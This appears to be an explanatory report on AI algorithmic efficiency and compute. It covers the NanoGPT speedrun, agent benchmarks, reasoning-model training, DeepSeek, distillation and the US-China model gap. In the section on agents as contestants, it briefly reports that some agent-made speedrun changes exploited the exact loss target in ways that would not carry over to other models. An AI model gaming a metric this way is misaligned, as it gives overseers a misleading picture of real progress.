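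MiniMax and Z.ai are both catching up with the leading labs. If they could copy better algorithms instead of searching for them, most of their R&D compute should go to final training runs. Neither company comes close to that, which Epoch AI takes as evidence that copying does not remove the need for experiments. Denain and Wu are more cautious. MiniMax spends a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, as would be expected if copying reduced the need for experiments, but Z.ai's share is about the same as OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

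Rich labs' discoveries are also weaker evidence than they seem that better algorithms take a lot of compute to find. Google had vast amounts of compute in 2017, but the experiments in the transformer paper ran on one machine with eight chips. Rich labs can hire the best researchers as well as buy the most chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google's ability to attract the transformer's inventors may have mattered more to the discovery than its compute did.

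A better answer would require labs to report all the compute used to develop an innovation, including failed trials. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to estimate how much of their experimental compute ends up in published papers. Cunningham and colleagues consider how R&D spending is divided among people, data, experiments and AI assistants to be one of the biggest unknowns in forecasting AI progress. Those figures would also help show how far extra research labour could make up for fewer experiments.

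Post-training is the largest omission from Barnett's catalogue. Barnett expected post-training innovations to need less compute than those in pre-training, but warned that this could change as developers did more reinforcement learning. Post-training now takes a lot of compute even at a small developer. To train OLMo 3's reasoning models, the Allen Institute had them write solutions to problems and rewarded the correct ones. The solutions averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and writing them took about eight times as long as the training step that followed.

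Each experiment in this kind of training therefore includes a lot of inference. Reinforcement learning took 1.3 million of OLMo 3's development chip-hours, which would keep eight H100s busy for more than 18 years. The Allen Institute had no reason to find out how few of those hours it needed, so a cap of eight chips might have forced it to give up most of the work or to find a way of doing it with far less compute.

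## The NanoGPT speedrun, where hardware is fixed and the code changes

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that began in 2024. Entrants train a small language model on eight H100 chips and try to reach a set loss as fast as possible. They can't add chips, so improvements have to come from better methods and code.

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets out the rules and the early records. The target is a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. That loss is equivalent to guessing among about 27 equally likely tokens. Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, took 45 minutes to reach it, and that time became the baseline. Entrants may change almost anything except the streams of training and test text. Because results vary from run to run, entrants must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

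*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported the current record of 6.7 seconds in October, about 400 times faster than the starting time. Progress was uneven. Sixteen records in 2024 made training 12.6 times faster. The next 74 made it only 3.2 times faster, and most of them cut the time by less than 2%. Two more records then made it another ten times faster. The table shows some of the main changes.

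| Change | Time before and after | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, a new optimizer | 31.4 to 24.9 minutes | Optimizer |
| New activation function and other updated components | 22.3 to 15.2 minutes | Architecture |
| Muon's extra work divided among the eight chips | 15.2 to 13.1 minutes | Low-level code |
| Newer version of PyTorch, the software library behind the contest's code | 13.1 to 12.0 minutes | Low-level code |
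| 16-bit numbers for intermediate results | 8.2 to 7.8 minutes | Precision |
| Attention over longer passages, with a routine that skips unneeded pairs of tokens | 7.2 to 5.0 minutes | Architecture and low-level code |
| More 8-bit arithmetic, narrower attention and merged routines | 73.8 to 67.8 seconds | Precision, architecture and low-level code |
| New optimizer, shallower network, more 8-bit arithmetic and other changes | 67.6 to 39.9 seconds | All four |
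| Hints from a table of token sequences | 39.9 to 6.7 seconds | Architecture, with a lookup table |

Later entrants often combined several types of change in one record, so their effects are hard to separate. Gundlach, who led the reconstruction of gains up to 2023, asked the AI model Claude to assign each record to one category. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), he reports that architecture contributed the most.

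### How three of the changes work

Muon is an optimizer, a rule for changing a model's parameters at each training step. For each matrix of parameters, training produces a gradient, a matrix of the same shape that describes how the loss responds to small changes in those parameters. A gradient is a sum of independent directions, each with its own strength. Usually a few are much stronger than the rest, so an ordinary update mostly follows those few. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal before updating the parameters.

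An exact calculation would be too slow. Muon instead scales the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1, then uses matrix multiplications that have this effect on every strength s:

new s = 3.4445 × s − 4.7750 × s³ + 2.0315 × s⁵

Muon repeats the step five times. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and then 0.71, while a strength of 1 ends at 0.70, so a tenfold difference almost disappears. According to Jordan, this adds less than 2% to training time, and the model needs about a third less text to reach the same loss. In *modded nanogpt remixed*, a project that reorganises the contest's code to compare methods cleanly, the same tuned transformer took 10 minutes 15 seconds with Adam, the standard optimizer, and 6 minutes 7 seconds with Muon.

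Lower precision makes each operation faster. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and it has half as much data to move. But an 8-bit number has at most 256 possible values, so rounding can ruin the training. Entrants therefore scale the numbers in a matrix to fill the available range, do the calculation, and then reverse the scaling. They began with the network's last layer in early 2025 and extended the technique to most of its large matrix multiplications in 2026.

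The latest record relies on n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. Brunborg noticed that the machine's CPUs were mostly idle, and used them to build a table of which tokens follow each n-gram in 37 billion tokens of text. At each point in a passage, the model receives the most common continuations as hints, and it learns how much weight to give them. On some rare passages, including quotations from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, the hints cut the loss from 3.4–4.6 to 0.03–0.19, which means the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 1–3% to 83–97%. Most of the overall gain came from more ordinary phrases.

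The sixfold speedup is therefore somewhat larger than the gain in algorithmic efficiency, because Brunborg's entry uses processors that earlier entrants left idle and text that, for the most part, the network itself never trains on. Large models would probably gain less from such a table, because they have already learned many common phrases from trillions of tokens.

### What the 700-fold figure includes

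Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They compare training times on the same chips, so the figure excludes faster hardware. But it includes code-level advances, so the gain per chip-hour is not purely a reduction in FLOP. The contest accounted for a factor of about 31 by March 2026, and the remaining factor of roughly 23 came from improvements between OpenAI's original model and Karpathy's 45-minute version.

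By contrast, the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 with Karpathy's nanochat is partly due to faster hardware. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, whereas nanochat needs about three hours on eight H100s. Gundlach estimates that computation became about ten times cheaper between those two generations of chips, which leaves a fall of about 60-fold due to software and data. This 60-fold figure isn't directly comparable with the 700-fold one, because nanochat's target was the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests, and that was the largest GPT-2 model.

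Gundlach himself estimates a gain of about 30-fold in FLOP for the small model with the training data held fixed, or 1.6-fold a year. Including better text and better use of it brings the total to around 300-fold. The data part is especially uncertain because it depends on how many times OpenAI's model went through its training text. He assumes ten passes and thinks the true number could be three times larger or smaller.

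Gundlach finds that training time in the speedrun fell almost entirely because training needed fewer operations. Everything else, including better use of the chips, made training only about 1.1 times faster. Karpathy's starting code was already well optimised, which helps explain the small gain. Still, 1.1 looks low, because dividing Muon's work among the chips and upgrading PyTorch together made training 1.27 times faster, and neither changed what the model learned from each token. Other changes may have offset part of that gain by leaving the chips less busy, or Gundlach's FLOP estimates, made with the help of AI models, may be wrong.

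### What the search cost

A 90-second trial in this contest runs on eight H100s and costs about 40 cents at $2 per chip-hour. Two contributors who together set 25 records each used about $3,000 to $4,000 of compute, much of it on a single chip at a time. One of them said the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute. From their accounts, a 1% cut in training time took about 14 to 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. They spent most of those hours on ideas that failed.

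*modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three students set a record in May 2026 after dozens of failed experiments with optimizers, activation functions and training schedules. They added a gate that lets each part of the network learn how strongly to apply a modified form of attention. The model then learned enough from each step that they could remove 30 steps from the schedule, which cut the record by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds.

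The labour needed for each further 1% improvement did not clearly rise as the record fell from three minutes to 90 seconds. This is weak evidence against rapidly diminishing returns, because the estimates of working time are rough. Early progress was easier partly because other researchers had already developed the techniques. In a Claude-assisted classification of the records up to March 2026, techniques taken directly from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7 to the 31-fold gain, adaptations a factor of about 3, and new inventions a factor of 1.6.

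The contest is therefore a good example of progress limited by ideas, but under unusual conditions. It fixes the hardware for the final run, but a contributor can afford thousands of trials. At a large lab, one trial at a tenth of the final run's size might cost $22 million, so the same researchers could test far fewer of their ideas.

### AI agents as contestants

The contest is also a convenient test for AI agents because trials are cheap and scored automatically. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned past records into 19 tasks. Each agent received the code for one record and had to reproduce the speedup of the next, sometimes with hints ranging from pseudocode to a paper-like description. Across 6,840 runs, even the best agents recovered less than half of the human gains. This was a poor result, since copying a known improvement should be easier than finding a new one,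 but the models tested are now old.

By April 2026, four records credited AI agents alongside human contributors. One agent discovered that the compiled code had not been applying a setting for months, which the human contributors had missed. Public information doesn't show how much people guided the agents or how many attempts failed.

A fairer way to compare agents with human researchers is to give both the same budget. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human below that budget and less above it. In July 2026, evaluators had six models try to improve on a record of 85.6 seconds, spending up to $10,000 on each. Retesting confirmed no improvement from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1%, which gave it a horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 cut it by about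 1.5%, for a horizon of $3,300.

These horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work. If a 1% improvement costs a human $1,000 instead of $2,500, both horizons fall below $200. If it costs $10,000, they rise to $9,400 and $14,400. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had constant access to 32 chips and used them wastefully. The contest's maintainer judged that only 50% to 60% of the speedup from these two models was worth adopting. Many of their changes were small adjustments to settings, and some exploited the exact loss target in ways that would not help another model.

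Agents have done better on a related contest that counts training steps instead of seconds and focuses on the optimizer. In May 2026, Prime Intellect, a company that sells compute for AI training, reported that its agents had reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. The agents needed about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which would cost at least $28,000 at $2 an hour. Staff intervened around 100 times. People later lowered the record to about 2,600 steps.

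Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 newer and older models working on their own. Claude Fable 5 made the most progress, cutting training to 3,010 steps after a day and 2,726 after almost nine days, which closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 only 8%. The ranking is rough because some runs were much longer than others, but the best agents have clearly improved a lot since the 2025 benchmark.

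The apple-picking model is one explanation for why agents do well at first and then slow down. It compares possible improvements to apples at different heights. An agent quickly and cheaply picks the apples within its reach but cannot get the higher ones, while a person works more slowly but can climb. Running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain, because the first run has already picked the apples that the second can reach. A better model can reach higher, which makes a new set of improvements cheap. The July results only partly fit the apple-picking model, because the newer agents' gains were still rising slowly after thousands of dollars of spending, whereas an agent with a fixed reach should eventually stop improving.

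### Two limits on faster code

Even agents that are very good at this work would face limits if they improved only part of the system, one of which is a ceiling on efficiency. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a routine that uses 50% of the hardware's capacity can at most double its output. Ordinary training at 25% utilisation could become at most four times faster. Lowering numerical precision has a similar limit, because a number needs at least one bit. A new method is not subject to the same ceiling because it can reduce the number of operations needed.

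The other limit comes from the parts that nobody has improved. Suppose that training needs two processes with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and that their compute costs add. Overall efficiency A is then:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both efficiencies are 2, then 1/A = 0.5 + 0.5, so A is 1. If AI agents then make the second process ten times more efficient, A₂ rises to 20 and 1/A = 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, so A rises only to about 1.8. Even if A₂ were infinite, A could not exceed 2 unless the first process also improved.

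AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that the system had made an important routine in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. That implies the routine took only about 5% of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. These savings are worth a lot of money to Google, but they are small compared with a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency.

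Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test. Progress could then come in spurts. Agents would rapidly improve the parts they are good at, and overall progress would slow as the remaining parts came to use most of the resources. How long a spurt lasts would depend on whether agents, including those now working inside the large labs, learn to improve the other parts too.

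### Whether the gains carry over to large models

In October 2024, Jordan tested the contest's code on a larger model. At 124 million parameters, the code was then about 3.5 times faster than the starting version. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with it matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. The gain was therefore about 2.5-fold at 12 times the size. Part of the drop from 3.5 could come from comparing the larger models by test score instead of loss.

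Jordan accepts that some techniques are unlikely to scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on the scores it gives to possible next tokens. Gundlach finds slightly larger gains in smaller models, although the results at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters are similar. He suspects that some techniques work only at one model size, as a finely tuned learning rate might. None of the contest's innovations clearly resembles the transformer or the Chinchilla rule, whose advantages grow with compute.

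Other developers have nevertheless adopted some of the speedrun's techniques. Karpathy says that many of the recent improvements in nanochat, which is aimed at the performance of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, came from the speedrun. Two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are far larger than any model in the contest. Their engineers evidently expected it to help at that scale, but adoption alone doesn't show how much compute it saved. Jordan's $233 run cost about a millionth as much as a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so it is weak evidence of how the contest's other techniques would perform at the frontier.

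## Reasoning models and DeepSeek, a new method copied with less compute

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model. Reasoning models raised test scores sharply without a matching rise in pre-training compute. About four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that US export controls cut off from the best American chips, released a comparable model called R1. R1 probably took about a tenth as much training compute as o1. This comparison is much less controlled than the speedrun, where everyone had the same eight chips, but it involves labs near the frontier with different hardware.

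### How a model learns to reason

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, whereas an ordinary language model starts its answer at once. In this working, the model can split up the problem, check a step or abandon an approach. Developers teach this mainly through reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or code with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, the checker rewards the successful attempts, and training makes the steps in those attempts more likely, so nobody has to write out the correct reasoning.

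DeepSeek's version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares a model's attempts at the same problem with one another:

credit for an attempt = (its reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then gets a credit of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the current model solves only some of the time.

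This training can take little compute at first. Generating a token takes roughly 2 FLOP for each parameter the model uses. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so a solution of 10,000 tokens takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Eight attempts at each of 100,000 problems would take about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a five-thousandth of the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, the model on which it built R1. Real training takes more compute, because developers reuse problems and chips run inefficiently when generating text one token at a time. Still, a lab could add reasoning to a model it already had with a small fraction of the original compute, and it had plenty of room to use more later.

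Long reasoning also increases the compute needed to run a model. If R1 answered 100 million questions a day at 10,000 tokens each, it would use as much compute in about eight weeks as DeepSeek used to train it.

### Higher scores from much the same pre-training

Epoch AI finds that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Since the first reasoning models came out, the top score has risen by 14 points a year. The two trend lines are also nearly 5 points apart in September 2024, so the new method brought a sudden jump as well as faster growth.

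Some pairs of models allow a closer comparison, because both members share the same pre-training or probably do.

| Pair | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, two versions from July 2025 | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) and o1 | 129.4 | 142.7 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 | 143.6 | 158.7 | 15.1 |

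The two Chinese pairs are the better evidence, because OpenAI has not confirmed that its pairs share a base model and may have made Instant smaller so that it replies quickly. The gains in the Chinese pairs equal about a year of progress at the old rate. Even the gain from V3 to R1 may not come entirely from long reasoning. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025, and the new version scored 137.1, which is 60% of the way from the original V3's score to R1's.

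A single discovery could explain the jump in 2024, but it would not by itself produce 14 points a year for the next two years. Labs also let models think for longer. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more compute on each answer. The Pro version added 0.5 points to o3 and 0.3 to GPT-5 in 2025, but 2.1 to GPT-5.4 and 3.0 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. Each score is uncertain by two or three points in either direction, so the larger gains are only weak evidence that extra thinking has become more valuable.

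The growth of reinforcement learning is harder to measure because leading labs rarely disclose how much compute they use for it. Their spending on data is an indirect sign. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated tasks for reinforcement learning.

The tasks have also become longer. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026) ("Why are American models ahead again?"), the entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng writes that developers now train agents in real or simulated software environments, where a model has to understand a code base, find the fault, run tests and try again. Each attempt takes far more compute than answering a mathematics problem but still produces only one reward.

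Ho observed in Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This is weaker evidence that ideas can replace hardware than it seems, because the known figures mostly cover pre-training, and labs were moving compute into post-training and longer answers, where outsiders can't count it. Reasoning was a new idea that raised scores immediately, but it also gave labs two more ways to turn extra compute into better performance.

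### What DeepSeek did with a tenth of the compute

R1 came out in January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview and 34 days after the full o1. It scored 4 points above the preview on Epoch's index and 3 points below the full version. OpenAI had shown that the method worked but had not published how to do it.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and, more speculatively, that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the reasoning stage, so it is mostly an estimate of GPT-4o's compute. OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of either model.

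If the estimates are right, DeepSeek made most of its compute saving before it copied the reasoning method. V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twelfth of the figure for GPT-4o, and scored slightly higher, although the margins of error overlap. It came out seven months after the first GPT-4o, which is fast even for catch-up progress. The reasoning stage then raised the score by nearly 7 points, using perhaps a fifth more compute.

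R1's apparently low cost shook the stock market in early 2025. At the 25% utilisation and $2 an hour assumed earlier for a rented H800, V3's final run would take 3.7 million chip-hours and cost $7.4 million. The full range of earlier assumptions gives $4 million to $19 million. These estimates leave out salaries, data, failed runs, earlier models and the reasoning stage. If DeepSeek used 77% to 90% of its research compute outside final runs, as MiniMax and OpenAI did, the research compute behind V3 would have cost $32 million to $74 million. That is several times the cost of the final run but under 2% of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024.

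### Three ways to keep up

In April 2026, Ho asked whether a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute could compete with them. Such a gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Ho judges each strategy by whether it helps the poorer lab more than its rivals. A method that halves the compute every lab needs would leave the tenfold gap unchanged.

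The poorer lab could invent better methods faster, because a shortage of chips gives its researchers a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute. A lab with an enormous training run has more to lose if a new method fails. DeepSeek's GRPO and multi-head latent attention show that poorer labs can produce important methods. But richer labs can run more experiments, pay researchers more and gain more from methods that work best at large scale. Ho notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. OpenAI also developed reasoning models, which may be the one recent invention large enough to offset a tenfold gap.

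Copying a method is easier because the follower already knows it works. Ho's example from outside language models is the copying of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design built a rival, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute and scored 80% on a standard test, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. Ho has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the reasoning method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

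A follower still has to find out which details matter and then train a model, which might take three months. The leader keeps making progress during that time. Richer labs can also copy poorer ones, most easily when the poorer lab publishes its methods and models, as DeepSeek does. Ho therefore doubts that copying comes close to making up for a tenfold gap.

The third strategy is distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. A former Alibaba engineer says in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) that distillation is appealing because a lab pays once for the answer to a hard question and can then use it many times. In one Chinese paper the reporters reviewed, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them to make 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to further train a Qwen model.

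DeepSeek tested how much this can achieve by training Qwen models of several sizes on about 800,000 examples made with R1. The table gives their scores on AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest; MATH, a set of mostly easier contest problems; and GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
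| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The examples are about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion in total. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly $1,700 of compute, not counting Qwen's own pre-training. The resulting model came within 10 percentage points of R1 on all three tests. The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but got less than half of R1's score on the other two tests, including GPQA, where guessing alone would give 25%.

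Ho estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH, so relying on one test could be misleading. For broad ability, Ho guesses from weak evidence that the reduction is several-fold. Part of that evidence is that OLMo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of how it was trained. Another part is that people preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time.

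The amounts of data in dispute are far larger than DeepSeek's set. According to Qi, Anthropic accused teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of using about 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and reported even larger activity in September. The companies have not confirmed all the details. Ho calculates that MiniMax's alleged share could have supplied 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for the Qwen models.

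Distillation also has limits that more data cannot remove. Models trained this way tend to do well on the tests their developers had in mind and less well elsewhere. A lab that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still needs its own reinforcement learning, with the compute and simulated environments it requires. The owner of the stronger model can also cut off access. Ho concludes that the three strategies together could shrink the effect of a tenfold gap severalfold but probably not eliminate it.

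### How far behind Chinese models are in 2026

Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the US, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the exact lag depends on the method of measurement. Labs release models at intervals, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American ones. Counting from the weaker model's release overstates the lag, and counting from the stronger one's understates it. The next table gives both lags for some leading Chinese releases, using the American models that set records on Epoch's index.

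| Chinese model | Release | Score | Months since the last US record it beat | Months since the first US record it did not beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 4 | 1 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | 10 | 9 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, updated | August 2026 | 155.2 | 8 | 6 |

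R1 was unusually close, and DeepSeek's later models have not repeated that result. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested V4 Pro independently and put it about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model was level with American ones released about two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have trained on. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, with 97% against 100% on one contest. But it scored 46% against 79% on a test of abstract reasoning, and 44% against 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. CAISI has a national interest in the result, but Epoch's index shows a similar gap.

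Kimi K3 looked much stronger. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the best American models at building web pages and other user interfaces in tests run by the evaluator Arena. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, judged that K3 had cut the gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. In its account, with R1, DeepSeek had switched to reasoning faster than many American companies, whereas Moonshot succeeded with K3 by scaling up things that everyone already knew mattered, including data, architecture and training environments. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* (2026) gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times that of V3, which makes K3 a doubtful example of achieving more with less compute.

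K3's abilities were also uneven. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found it well below the latest leading models at tasks such as writing code that exploits a security flaw. The Decoder suggests distillation could explain this, since it passes on some skills better than others. Moonshot may also have put more effort into ordinary programming.

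Gaps stated as percentages have swung much more than these lags. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. But by early December, Qi reports, the best Chinese model on the index run by the company Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 points, 28% below Claude Fable 5.2's 65. Artificial Analysis had revised its index in late October, adding harder problems, real software work and more private tests. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one.

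The revision shows that easy tests can hide a gap between models. Two models that both score above 95% on a test look nearly equal, however different they are. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI quotes, had already said that the gap might actually be widening.

### Money without chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2026 that China was six to 18 months behind the US in AI, mainly because of limited computing power rather than a lack of talent, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*. TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) adds that he told investors DeepSeek's compute could support only models on the order of ten billion parameters. DeepSeek's V3 model already had 671 billion parameters, so he presumably meant the parameters used for each token. Liang wanted money from these investors, which gave him a reason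 to blame a shortage of chips rather than a shortage of ideas.

Money is no longer an obvious obstacle for DeepSeek. TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* (2026) reported in November that the company had raised 105.5 billion yuan, or about $15 billion, in a round led by the technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. That would buy about 1,700 times the compute DeepSeek used to train R1, at the earlier price of compute. American labs can usually turn capital into compute, so it is hard to tell which of the two limits them, but a Chinese lab can have the capital and still be unable to get the chips.

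Chinese labs have partly avoided the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries or using smuggled ones. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that a US rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires licences and is meant to keep Chinese companies from using large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres.

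Chinese chips are the long-term alternative. Liang expected Huawei to start delivering chips for training as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. DeepSeek already runs finished models on Huawei's Ascend chips, and on December 1 it released its software for doing so, as Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. Moving customer queries to Huawei chips can free Nvidia chips for research. DeepSeek's newest model, V4.1 Flash, came out in October, and TMTPost's *DeepSeek新模型升级，梁文锋正在为具身智能铺路？* (2026) describes it as an upgrade aimed at programming.

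### Whether scarcity makes labs more efficient

Many people conclude from DeepSeek that a shortage of chips forces a lab to become more efficient, and there is some evidence for this. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November with 750 billion parameters and says that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. But scarcity is not the only reason to save compute, since American labs also want to lower their costs. Qi notes that some models from OpenAI and Google now compete on price as well as ability.

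The average lag allows a rough check. Suppose the effective compute of leading models grows 50-fold a year, from fivefold growth in training compute and a tenfold gain from software. A lag can then be converted into a gap in effective compute:

gap = 50^(months of lag ÷ 12)

A seven-month lag implies a 9.8-fold gap in effective compute. If Chinese labs also have about a tenth of the compute, they get almost exactly as much from each FLOP as American labs do. If software improves threefold a year instead, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and a seven-month lag implies a 4.9-fold gap, so Chinese labs would be about twice as efficient. Part of that advantage would come from distillation, which relies on compute that American labs have already paid for. Both results fit Ho's conclusion that labs with less compute can offset at most part of a tenfold disadvantage, but neither supports the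 stronger claim that scarcity has made chips unimportant.

The tenfold gap is the least certain number in this calculation. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much compute K3 took. If Chinese labs also used rented or smuggled chips, the true gap would be smaller than official figures suggest, and the labs would be less efficient than they appear.

The same problem affects any attempt to treat the export controls as a natural experiment, in which a government changes one input and researchers observe the result. The controls reduced Chinese labs' access to chips for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas. But American labs also pay researchers more and have attracted many of the best Chinese ones, so some of the Chinese labs' lag may reflect talent. Access to American models' outputs, on the other hand, shortens the lag. In an AsiaOne article, a US official said industrial-scale distillation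 is the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The latest restrictions give more direct evidence of what limits Chinese labs now. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses its overseas compute altogether, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. It would still have the same researchers and ideas, so Moonshot evidently regards compute as its binding constraint. This forecast comes from anonymous sources, who did not say what share of Moonshot's compute is overseas.

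Z.ai's difficulties suggest that access to stronger models matters too. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person told the newspaper that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay it, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. The delay may also have had ordinary technical causes, since the model is four times the size of the last one.

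The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the US government and American labs as tightening access to both chips and the American models that Chinese models learn from. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will therefore be hard to tell how much each restriction contributed.

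## Money, chips and power in the data-centre buildout of 2024 to 2026

Moonshot depends on chips that US rules may soon stop it from getting. American labs can buy whatever suppliers will sell them, but they also complain of too little compute. Before investment becomes working compute, factories must make processors and memory, builders must put up data centres, and power companies must connect them. Residents may also object. The slowest of these steps limits how fast a lab's compute can grow.

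### Rents and idle chips

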